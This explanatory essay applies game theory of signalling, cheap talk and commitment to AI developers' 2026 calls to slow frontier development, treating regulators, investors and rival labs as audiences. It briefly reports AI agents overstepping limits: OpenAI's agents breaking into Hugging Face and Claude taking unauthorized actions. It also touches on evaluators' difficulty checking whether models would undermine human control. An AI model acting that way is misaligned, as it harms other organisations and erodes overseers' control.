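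There is little evidence for the mechanism apart from Amodei's own account. The best evidence is that the main developers have adopted similar safety frameworks, which promise particular safeguards once a model reaches particular levels of capability. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. This order fits the idea that the others copied Anthropic to keep up in recruitment. But governments were asking for such policies throughout this period, and at a summit in Seoul a few days after DeepMind published its framework, 16 companies promised to publish their own. The spread of embedded evaluators is just as hard to interpret. The White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry within three weeks of Anthropic's commitment, but the practice spread through the government, and there is no sign that job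 applicants influenced it.

Mark Zuckerberg, who opposes coordinated pacing, also believes that developers have a commercial reason to be cautious. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, quotes him as writing that people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", which gives developers a strong incentive to fix the problem. He is surely right about agents that ignore their users, but customers have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. For example, the victim in July was Hugging Face, and a customer whose own work was finished on time might not have minded much.

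Amodei spoke to business customers on 15 September at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. He told them that businesses were using only 5% or 10% of the value that existing AI could provide, so even a freeze would leave them plenty to do. He also said it was tempting to attack a competitor after an accident, but more responsible for each company to examine its own record. One might expect a company selling itself as the safe choice to dwell on OpenAI's accident. His restraint is only weak evidence against the marketing explanation, because customers also like graciousness.

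### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think the companies warn about AI to make their products look powerful, rather than to make themselves look careful. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* says "The paranoia is the marketing." In May 2026 the linguist Emily Bender called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She thinks they distract people from harm that AI is already doing to workers and the environment. The charge that the warnings promote the product goes back at least to 2023, when the journalist Brian Merchant argued that OpenAI wanted people to believe its product could remake or unmake the world.

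The timing of the companies' June statements gives this explanation some support. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* noted that Anthropic filed confidential papers to sell shares on 1 June, three days before it proposed the option of a pause. OpenAI filed on 8 June, the same day that Altman and Pachocki proposed an organisation able to slow development. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, and the next day Amodei called for binding regulation.

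A warning fails Spence's test as a signal of power, though, because a developer with a mediocre model can predict catastrophe as easily as one with an excellent model. Business customers don't need to rely on warnings, since they can try the models and read the rankings. Investors and journalists find it harder to judge a model for themselves, so a warning might impress them more.

Fear is also an odd way to sell things, and airlines don't advertise by warning that their planes may crash. The computer scientist Cal Newport objects to what he calls "doom trolling", and in *Dear AI Companies* he asks AI developers to behave like normal consumer companies, which explain what their products are good for and affirm that they don't intend to cause a catastrophe. Normal companies presumably do this because it sells more. AI might be an exception when the danger is also the selling point. A company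 that warns that its model can find flaws in almost any software is describing a product many security teams would like to buy. But Amodei's September essay was mostly about losing control of AI agents, and nobody wants to buy an agent that its maker can't control. The advertising theory therefore explains warnings about AI's capabilities much better than warnings about losing control of it.

*Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, an essay by critics of AI, argues that their own side relies too heavily on calling things hype, including when it dismisses talk of doom as advertising. The essay accepts that there is plenty of hype, but calls this response "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is happening.

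The Next Web suggests that the warnings could also serve as "reputational insurance", letting a company say "we warned you" after a disaster. But the same warning would help a plaintiff show that the company had known about the danger and carried on.

### Offering enough restraint to avoid a stricter law

Voters and lawmakers can punish a developer as well as reward it. This gives companies a reason to pre-empt strict rules by offering voluntary restraint or milder rules. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this for industrial pollution. Firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether to campaign for a stricter law, and if they do, both sides lobby. Because campaigning takes time and money, citizens will accept less cleanup than the law would bring. Firms can therefore prevent a campaign by cleaning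 up just enough that citizens no longer find it worthwhile.

In a simplified version, a strict AI law would be worth 100 to the public and cost the developers 100. A campaign for it has a 50% chance of success and costs the public F. If it fails, the public keeps whatever restraint the developers have already offered. The campaign is not worth starting if that restraint is worth at least 100 − 2F to the public. Developers that offer nothing and fight can expect to lose 50, so they will not offer restraint that costs them more than 50.

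| Cost of the campaign | Restraint needed to prevent it | What the developers do | Public's net gain | Developers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | Offer nothing and fight | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 40 | Offer 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 20 | Offer 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 0 | Offer nothing, and face no campaign | 0 | 0 |

As the campaign becomes cheaper, the developers offer more, but once it is cheap enough, they would rather fight. The full model can produce the same pattern. Maxwell and colleagues also found that, under fairly broad conditions, successful pre-emption leaves both sides better off than a political fight would. In the second row, the public would have netted only 20 from campaigning against developers that had offered nothing. Pre-emption therefore need not harm the public, though the public may still get much less protection than would be best for society.

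Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although the government did not yet regulate them. Maxwell and colleagues found that releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, though those states may differ in other ways too. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested by experiment how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict laws, especially when every company in the industry had joined.

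By September 2026, campaigning against AI had become much easier. Berkowitz wrote that data centres were unpopular, that people were panicking about doom, and that legislators had realised, 51 days before the midterm elections, that they could gain politically by cracking down. Some were begging the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to keep it in session to deal with AI. Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal, which would hurt the developers far more than pacing. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown "that's not on its terms".

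The pressure might not have lasted. Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, reported that experts feared the chance to regulate would soon pass as the elections approached. If so, the developers needed to satisfy lawmakers for only a few weeks. On 29 September, technology executives had lunch at the White House with President Trump and Johnson. *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (The News International, 2026) described calls for regulation as reaching a new peak at the time. The result was a voluntary accord, and by the end of November there was still no new law. Pre-emption would explain this outcome, but so would Congress simply failing to agree.

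Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions don't fit pre-emption well. Amodei's proposal to let the government block training runs goes well beyond the minimum lawmakers might have accepted. Both companies also made new appeals on 30 November, after the elections, when a company concerned only with the elections could have kept quiet.

The model also assumes that firms cannot withdraw their restraint later. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep using it, but a developer can drop a promise to slow down as soon as campaigners stop pressing for it. Campaigners who expect this should give the promise less weight, and developers would then have to offer something harder to reverse.

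### Safety as an argument against regulation

Developers can also use the state of AI safety science to pre-empt regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that developers present their safety tests as rigorous enough for the public to rely on, but too new to write into law. Both claims favour voluntary frameworks. In 2023 OpenAI called the science of evaluating AI risks "nascent" and urged the government to help it mature. In 2024 Amodei used the same word in a letter about a Californian safety bill, as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Developers could also adopt voluntary frameworks with little disruption to their business. When Anthropic introduced its own in 2023, it assured customers that their current uses of Claude would not change.

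Yew and Judge's argument is about the effect on lawmakers, which is the same whatever the developers intended. They do not say that the tests are useless or that the developers are insincere. A useful method can still be immature, and a law that fixed its details too early might do harm. The argument fits the years before 2026 better than it fits Amodei's recent essays, which ask for binding requirements.

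The companies used to say other things in Washington. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles from around four political events between 2023 and 2025 and found that the most common patterns of industry influence included claims that regulation stifles innovation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) records that in March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", while Google described a global competition that policy decisions would settle. This suited the Trump administration, which had just made American leadership in AI its priority. By September 2026 the public wanted to hear about safety. The change of message fits the change of audience, but OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company in the meantime, which gave the companies a good reason to change their minds.

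### Why one call prompts another

Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, yet on 12 September he and Altman both endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. Concern about how the public would interpret their silence can explain the hurry. Before any developer has spoken, people learn nothing from silence, so a public that thinks half of all developers are careful gives a silent one about 50 of the possible 100. Once a leading developer has called for caution, people expect other careful developers to agree, and silence starts to look like carelessness. A company that stays silent may then lose the whole 50, while one that agrees loses 1. More generally, Rosenstock argues that the meaning of a message depends partly on the messages the sender chose not to send.

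OpenAI had more to lose than most by staying silent, because its agents had caused the July attack. Under the model of pre-emption, the two leaders also have another reason to match each other. Maxwell and colleagues found that each firm would prefer to let the others clean up, but will do its share if the campaign would otherwise go ahead. Anthropic's call for caution would hardly have reassured Congress if OpenAI had refused to join it.

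Altman's short post agreeing with Amodei is weaker evidence of belief than the 3,800-word essay that prompted it. Going first takes more conviction, or at least more nerve, because nobody would have blamed Amodei for saying nothing that Saturday. But OpenAI had called for mandatory safety requirements three days earlier, so Altman was not just reacting to Amodei. The first explanation also predicts quick agreement from a developer that had only been waiting for its rival to speak first.

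Not everybody joined. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to the developers, said that companies should pause if a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". Zuckerberg's refusal is harder to explain, since Meta is a developer and silence should have made it look careless too. But ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he replied that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." He evidently wanted people to think Meta was careful, and pointed to a delay instead of signing a statement. In Spence's terms, the delay is the better signal if safety was really the reason for it, but the evidence for that is mainly Meta's word.

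This explanation can account for Zuckerberg's refusal as easily as for Altman's agreement, which is a weakness. Anyone can say afterwards that Altman's audience wanted solidarity and Zuckerberg's wanted independence. The explanation rules something out only if we can say beforehand what each audience will reward. Pre-emption does a little better, because Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes were most effective at reducing support for strict laws when every company took part. Developers who hoped to avoid a ban therefore had good reason to want Meta to join them. Once Zuckerberg had refused, they had good reason to prefer a mild law that Meta would have to obey.

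## Whether words alone tell us anything

A developer could have made the September appeals out of fear, greed or a desire for praise, and making them took little sacrifice. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it requires no sacrifice, binds no one and can't be checked when it is made. Anyone could confirm some of what the appeals said, for example that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. But outsiders could not check how fast Anthropic's unreleased models were improving, or whether Altman would slow down if Amodei did.

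People often take advice they cannot check, and they are often right to, because the adviser wants roughly what they want. The more the two sides' interests differ, the less a listener can learn from what the adviser says.

### What a lawmaker can learn from a developer

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who advises a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Suppose the sender is a developer that knows how dangerous AI is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the receiver is a lawmaker who considers every value equally likely. The lawmaker chooses how strict the rules will be, also from 0 to 1, and wants the strictness to equal the danger. The developer wants the rules stricter than that by an amount b, perhaps because stricter rules would hurt its rivals. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual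 strictness and the strictness it wants.

When b is 0.1, the developer can't credibly report the exact danger it sees. If the lawmaker believed every report, a developer that saw a danger of 0.4 would report 0.5 to get the rule it wanted. She would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would exaggerate more, and exact figures would soon be meaningless.

Vaguer statements can survive. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", with the boundary at x. On hearing "low", the lawmaker chooses the middle of the lower range, x/2. On hearing "high", she chooses (1 + x)/2. A developer that sees a danger of exactly x must like these two rules equally, so the rule it wants, x + b, has to lie halfway between them:

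x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b.

At b = 0.1 the boundary is 0.3, and the two rules are 0.15 and 0.65. A developer at the boundary wants a rule of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. If it sees less danger than 0.3 it prefers the rule of 0.15, and if it sees more it prefers 0.65, so it tells the truth without anyone checking. A third word, such as "medium", would work only if b were below 1/12. If b is 1/4 or more, the boundary disappears and even a developer that saw no danger would say "high", so the word conveys no information.

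Sobel and Crawford proved that, under much more general assumptions, the sender still in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. The sender conveys more when the two sides' interests are closer. With b at 0.1, a choice between two words cuts the lawmaker's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. It cuts the developer's average loss by the same amount, so before the developer learns how great the danger is, it too would prefer that the lawmaker could partly believe it.

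"High" is still a weak warning here, because it covers 70% of the scale. If the developer instead wants rules laxer by 0.1, the boundary is at 0.7. "Low" then covers most of the scale and leads to a rule of 0.35, while "high" means a danger above 0.7 and leads to a rule of 0.85. A warning is therefore stronger evidence from a company that would prefer lax rules, and a reassurance is stronger evidence from one that would prefer strict rules.

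A company that wants regulation only as a barrier against competitors is a harder case, since it may want that barrier whatever the danger. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, such a speaker's words can still carry information, but only if the speaker doesn't care which words it uses. A lawmaker would then be relying on the company to tell the truth when it had no reason to prefer either honesty or lying. If the company's and the lawmaker's interests are completely opposed, the company's words convey no information.

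This model is hard to apply to Anthropic or OpenAI because nobody agrees on b. Sacks thinks it is large and positive. Amodei says that pacing hurts the leading laboratories' business interests, which implies that b is negative on money alone. The model also assumes that the developer knows the danger, but a real developer has only an opinion about it, so even an honest warning reveals only what the company believes.

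The lawmaker might also ignore the developer altogether, which is always an equilibrium. The developer then has no reason to choose its words carefully, so she has no reason to listen to them.

### Promises between rivals

Through their appeals, the developers were also telling each other, in substance, "I will slow down if you do." In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, such as the one with the payoffs used earlier for a 5% danger, each developer does better to race whatever the other does. Promising to slow down doesn't change the payoffs, so both developers make the promise and still race.

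The assurance game looks more hopeful, because at a 20% danger a developer that believes its rival will pause does best to pause as well. It would therefore want to keep a promise that its rival believed. But the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that promises may fail even here. A developer that secretly intends to race gets −10 if its rival pauses and −18 if its rival races, so it too wants its rival to pause and makes the same promise as an honest developer. Aumann concluded that an agreement in such a game "conveys no information about what the players will do".

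Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, contrasts two views of when a listener should believe a promise. The economist Joseph Farrell thought it was enough for the promise to be self-committing, meaning that the speaker will want to keep it if the listener believes it. Aumann required it to be self-signalling as well, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. In the assurance game, a promise to pause is self-committing but not self-signalling, while in the prisoner's dilemma it is neither.

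Aumann's objection applies to nearly any AI race, because a developer that races would almost always prefer a rival that doesn't. The objection would not apply if a developer that races did equally well whatever its rival did, since it would then gain nothing by lying about its plan to race.

### Experiments with promises

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared these two situations in experiments at the University of Manchester. Participants played in pairs, each choosing Red or Blue. In both games, each player earned 1,000 points if both chose Red, and a player who chose Red alone got nothing. In one game, a player who chose Blue earned 800 whatever the other did, so a player who meant to choose Blue had no reason to mislead the other. In the other game, Blue earned 700 against Blue and 900 against Red, so a player who meant to choose Blue gained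 if the other chose Red. In some sessions, the players told each other by computer what they intended to choose, but were free to choose differently.

Players said they would choose Red about 86% of the time in the first game and 81% in the second, but their choices differed much more. When both players had announced Red, both then chose it 93% of the time in the first game and only 25% of the time in the second. Given how people behaved in the second game, the most profitable plan was to announce Red and choose Blue.

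This result seems to support Aumann strongly, but Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found nearly the opposite in Barcelona. Only one player in each pair sent a message, in writing. This was again an assurance game in which a liar would gain from being believed. Senders promised to cooperate 95% of the time and kept 94% of those promises. The table shows how often both players cooperated in the two experiments.

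| Experiment | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, nothing to gain by lying | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, something to gain by lying | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, assurance game, message before choice | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, assurance game, choice before message | 16% | 38% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | not tested | 2% |

The difference in payoffs doesn't explain the disagreement, because Charness also ran his version with the payoffs from Manchester, and both players cooperated 84% of the time. He suggests that a single message may be easier to interpret than two simultaneous ones, that people may trust a written promise more than one on a screen, or that the students in the two cities expected different things of each other.

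The order of speaking and choosing also mattered. Farrell had suggested that Aumann's argument is convincing if players choose before they speak, but much less so if they speak first. Charness tested this by having some senders record their choice before writing their message, which the receivers knew. Cooperation fell from 86% to 38%, which was not significantly different from the rate without messages on his strictest statistical test. Two of the six groups almost always cooperated, while two others soon hardly cooperated at all.

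The September appeals had features of both arrangements. Amodei spoke first and the others answered, which avoided the confusion of simultaneous announcements, and the companies may not yet have settled their plans for later models. But a company that has already committed more than $100 billion to computing looks like a sender who chose before speaking. If its rivals see it that way, they will discount what it says about slowing down.

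In the prisoner's dilemma, 79% of Charness's senders promised to cooperate, but only 7 of the 71 who promised kept their word. So the Barcelona students kept their promises because it was in their interest, not simply because they felt bound by what they had written. However, Charness cites a 1977 experiment in which talking in person significantly increased contributions in a dilemma of this kind, so a conversation between two chief executives might achieve more than a written message between strangers.

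Credible promises don't guarantee a good result either. Clark and colleagues also tried a game in which players had an incentive to tell the truth. Both earned 1,000 points if both chose Red and 900 if both chose Blue. Players announced Red less than half the time, and most settled on Blue, apparently because the extra 100 points were not worth the risk. Two developers who fully trusted each other's word might likewise agree to keep racing if they thought a joint pause was only slightly better.

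### When talk can stop a race

The players in these experiments knew one another's payoffs, but real developers have to guess whether a rival is one of the few that would race no matter what. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that even a slight suspicion that a rival is of this type can make a race certain, and that cheap talk can sometimes prevent it.

In the model, two states decide whether to build new weapons, but the players could equally be developers deciding whether to race. Racing lowers a developer's payoff by c, an amount only that developer knows, and brings a small gain if its rival pauses. Pausing while the rival races lowers the payoff by more than the largest possible c. If both pause, each gets 0.

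Suppose the cost c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the gain from racing alone is 0.1, and the loss from pausing alone is 12. Only a developer with a cost below 0.1 would race against a rival that was sure to pause, and the chance of meeting such a developer is 1%. But that chance leads developers with slightly higher costs to race in self-defence, which raises the chance of meeting a racer to about 2.2%. Developers with still higher costs then race too, and the chance rises to 3.6%, then 5.3%, and so on until every developer races. This is the only equilibrium, even though 99% of developers would prefer to pause if they were sure their rival would.

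Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium for the case where each developer first sends either a conciliatory or an aggressive message. Developers with the highest costs of racing send the conciliatory message and mean it. Those with the lowest costs send it too, hoping to race against a rival that has paused. Only those in between send the aggressive message. A simpler pattern, in which only peaceful developers send the conciliatory message, would not be stable, because an aggressive message would provoke the rival and the aggressive developers would start to imitate the peaceful ones.

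The developers in between send the aggressive message because they care most about matching their rival, and sending it removes their doubt about what the rival will do. If both send it, both pause, since each has shown that it is not one of the toughest. If one sends an aggressive message and the other a conciliatory one, both race. If both send conciliatory messages, the peaceful developers pause and the tough ones race.

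With the numbers above, about 15% of developers are tough, 5% are in between and 79% are peaceful. A peaceful developer that receives a conciliatory message knows that its rival may be tough, but it takes the risk and pauses because it no longer has to worry about the middle group, through which fear would otherwise spread. Both developers pause about 63% of the time, whereas without messages they never would. If the gain from racing alone is only 0.01, so that one developer in a thousand would race regardless, both pause about 85% of the time. As that gain approaches zero, so does the chance of a race.

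So cheap talk can change what rivals do without revealing who is sincere. In this equilibrium, the most peaceful and the most dangerous developers both send the most conciliatory message. Baliga and Sjöström regard Britain's attempt to avoid a naval race with Germany in 1912, which the Germans rebuffed, as a sincere offer, and Hitler's 1935 promise to limit his fleet to 35% of Britain's as an insincere one. The calls for caution on 12 September were all conciliatory, as one would expect from either type of developer. Zuckerberg's refusal resembles the aggressive message, which in the model comes from a player who would match a rival's restraint if sure of it, not from the most ruthless one.

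This equilibrium works only if every developer understands what each combination of messages means, and they probably don't share so elaborate a code. There is also another equilibrium, in which they ignore all messages and race. Talk is also useless if the underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer can rely on words alone only if it already believes that very few of its rivals would race against a developer that had paused.

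### The same words to investors and regulators

Public statements also reach people the speaker did not mean to address. A developer that tells Congress its technology may escape control is also telling potential investors. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, found that a second audience can make an otherwise unconvincing statement believable, but can also keep a speaker from being honest when they would have been honest with one audience alone.

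In their model, the speaker knows which of two states is true, here whether the danger from AI is serious or slight, and each audience acts on what it believes. The speaker is honest in public only if, in each state, telling the truth brings a larger total payoff from the two audiences than lying would. The table shows how much more the developer gets from each audience by telling the truth than by lying, so a negative number means it would gain by lying to that audience.

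| Case | Regulators, if serious / slight | Investors, if serious / slight | Total, if serious / slight | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors matter little | +20 / +20 | −10 / +10 | +10 / +30 | Honest |
| Investors matter a lot | +20 / +20 | −30 / +30 | −10 / +50 | Empty |
| Opposite temptations | +50 / −25 | −30 / +40 | +20 / +15 | Honest |

In the top two rows, the developer wants rules that fit the danger. In private, it would tell regulators the truth but would always tell investors that the danger was slight. If investors matter little to the developer, it tells the truth in public because regulators are listening, and investors learn something they would not have learned if it had spoken to them alone. If investors matter a lot, it publicly says the danger is slight whatever the truth is, so regulators learn nothing.

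The bottom row describes a developer that would lie to both audiences in private. It would always tell regulators that the danger was serious, because it wants strict rules, and always tell investors that it was slight. In public, it has to tell both the same thing. When the danger is serious, calling it slight would hurt the developer more with regulators than it would help with investors. When the danger is slight, calling it serious would hurt it more with investors than it would help with regulators. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It means that a regulator who completely distrusts a company may still have reason to believe what it says in front of its investors.

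Investors can restrain exaggeration only if warnings frighten them. There is some evidence that they do. AI stocks fell after the September appeals and, as Martin notes, Altman said the same weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares. But the shares that fell were other companies', and investors may have been reacting more to the threat of a slowdown than to the danger itself. If investors instead take a warning as proof that the product is powerful, as some critics suspect, both audiences reward exaggeration.

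For a warning to be informative, the developer's gains and losses from giving it must also depend on whether the danger is serious. If calling the danger serious always gained a developer 50 with regulators and lost it 30 with investors, the developer would give the warning whether or not it was true. A warning can therefore be uninformative even when it hurts the developer with one audience.

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested the theory in a laboratory. Players passed on more information in games where the theory allows honesty than in games where it doesn't, and adding a second audience changed what the sender told the first audience.

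Farrell and Gibbons also observe that if all treaty negotiations took place in public, statesmen might only posture. Similarly, Amodei and Altman may be able to tell each other things in private that neither could say in front of investors, although competition law makes such conversations awkward. Outsiders hear only the public statements, which may be less informative.

### What a rival's agreement adds

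The September appeals were persuasive largely because they came from four competitors, and agreement among rivals seems like evidence that a claim is true. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) considers a decision maker who can consult two biased experts in turn, both of whom know the truth. If their biases point in opposite directions, she always gains by hearing both, and she may learn the whole truth if they can also answer each other in an extended debate. But consulting both never helps if their biases point the same way.

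Lu (2017) found that several advisers cannot reveal the whole truth if the decision maker allows for small errors in what each one observes. But it is still a good idea to consult people whose biases are small and opposite.

Competing companies can share a bias. Anthropic and OpenAI fight over customers, but both might gain from an audit rule that falls hardest on smaller firms, so a lawmaker who has heard one company support it learns little from hearing the other. Their interests may well differ on a freeze of the current ranking, which usually suits a leader better than a strong second. Agreement on a freeze would therefore be better evidence than agreement on audits. By the same reasoning, Hassabis's support for pacing in September deserved some weight, since Google was then behind and trying to catch up.

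Agreement also counts for less if one company merely follows another. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is serious. She believes that a developer will call for caution with a probability of 90% if it is serious and 60% if it is not, since the developer may have other reasons to do so. After one call, the chance that the danger is serious is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%.

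If a second developer decides independently and also calls for caution, the chance rises to 69%, but it stays at 60% if the second would have endorsed whatever the first said.

The critics in effect dispute the 60% chance of a call when the danger is slight. Anyone who thinks the developers would have made these calls regardless of the danger should put that chance at 90% too, and then the lawmaker stays at 50% however many calls there are.

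Shared pressure can make calls for caution less informative than imitation does. Suppose that when the danger is slight, the developers call for caution only because of a coming election, which prompts either all of them or none of them to do so. The probability that they all call is still 60%. When the danger is serious, each developer judges it separately, as before. The table shows the probability of serious danger after one, two or four calls, if no developer has refused.

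| Number of calls | Each decides separately | The others follow the first | Shared pressure if danger is slight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 84% | 60% | 52% |

In the last column, unanimity makes the warning less convincing. Four developers who judged a serious danger separately would all speak up only about 66% of the time, because at least one would often disagree or stay silent. Election pressure makes all four speak up whenever it operates, so unanimity is suspicious if the developers had a common reason to warn.

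The events of September fall between these columns. Altman's quick endorsement looks like following, although OpenAI had already asked for mandatory rules. Both companies were also reacting to the attack on Hugging Face. Statements based on the same incident are not independent evidence of the danger, even if neither company copied the other. OpenAI's knowledge of its own unreleased models would be independent evidence, but the public could not tell how much Altman's agreement rested on it.

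The same reasoning applies to Zuckerberg's refusal. If the four calls were independent and Meta were like the other developers, its refusal would lower the chance of serious danger from 84% to 56%. But Meta had opposed restrictions for months. If the lawmaker thought Meta had a 90% chance of refusing when the danger is serious and a 95% chance when it is not, the refusal lowers the chance of serious danger only to 83%. Had Meta agreed instead, that chance would have risen to 91%, making its endorsement stronger evidence than any one of the four actual calls.

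## What would make a promise to slow down credible

A developer that wants its rivals to rely on its promise has to give them a reason besides its word. The economist Thomas Schelling set out the general problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A general who burns the bridge behind his army can't retreat, and an enemy who sees it burn will believe that he means to fight. The general has strengthened his position by giving up a choice. Schelling saw the same logic in business. Companies have a legal right to sue and a right to be sued. Schelling called the second "the power to make a promise", because nobody would lend to a company that no court could force to repay.

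The burnt bridge and the enforceable loan are commitment devices, arrangements that make breaking a promise impossible or expensive.

### Paying now or paying later

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways leaders can make a commitment believable. They can tie their hands by arranging to be worse off later if they back down, for instance by making a public vow that voters will punish them for breaking. They can also sink costs by spending money now that they can't recover whatever they do next, for instance on mobilising troops.

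In the race model from the first explanation, winning is worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −90. Suppose a worried rival will pause if a developer convinces it that the developer is worried too, and will otherwise race. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 20% gains 18 by convincing the rival, because both then pause for 0 instead of racing for −18. A developer that puts the chance at 5% gains 9.5 by fooling the rival, because it can then race alone for 5 instead of racing together for −4.5. To prove that it is worried, a developer in this example therefore has to give up more than 9.5, nearly the value of winning, because a confident developer would give up anything less to fool the rival. The worried developer would be willing to give up as much as 18.

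Tying hands is cheaper than paying a sunk cost. Suppose the confident developer agrees to forfeit 6 if it races while its rival is pausing. Like the legal penalty of the same size in the first explanation, this makes racing alone worse for the developer than pausing together, so it keeps its promise and pays nothing. The rival can rely on the promise without knowing what the developer believes about the danger. A sunk cost reveals what the developer believes but doesn't change its later choices, because the developer can't get the money back by pausing.

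A penalty for breaking the promise is enough for a rival, who mainly wants to know whether the developer will slow down. A voter who wants to know whether the developer means what it says learns more from a sacrifice made up front. Fearon calls these two kinds of signal "tying hands" and "sinking costs". In his model of international disputes, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely than sinking costs does.

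*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied these ideas to AI and used two further categories. Instalment costs recur, like those of continuing inspections. Reducible costs are upfront costs that the sender can later recover, as when a developer invests in models that are easier to understand and eventually sells them. Imbrie and colleagues counted Anthropic's holding back its first Claude chatbot until after ChatGPT's release as a costly signal of restraint, because Anthropic gave up revenue. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman objected to the comparison with Anthropic.

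### Anthropic lets evaluators in

Amodei promised in September to give embedded evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can require redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that it cannot veto METR's conclusions.

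The main drawback for Anthropic is that outsiders see its secrets and may publish unwelcome findings, as METR soon did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster.

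That reason suits both a company worried about a race and one that wants to win it. The innocent reading of the arrangement is that Anthropic wants rivals and the public to be able to check its claims. The self-serving reading is that Anthropic gets a respectable endorsement with little extra effort, since it had already worked with METR for a year. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

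The November review suggests that METR won't just flatter its host. But Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of government bank supervisors, whom a bank can't dismiss. Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR, and the only penalty would be embarrassment if METR told the public.

It is also unclear what evaluators should check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An evaluator who certifies a model as safe therefore has no agreed standard to apply. It is much easier to check whether a company has started a training run, and evaluators who can do so make other promises more believable.

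### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic had slowed down once already. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and had stopped developing some new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. However, a company that stops work after an accident may only be repairing the damage. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary measures were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

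The delay Amodei announced on 30 November is better evidence of caution because, by his account, no incident prompted it. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that more than 100 technical staff moved from advancing capabilities to projects such as alignment.

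Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) added in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits, so the company can start in January with better methods.

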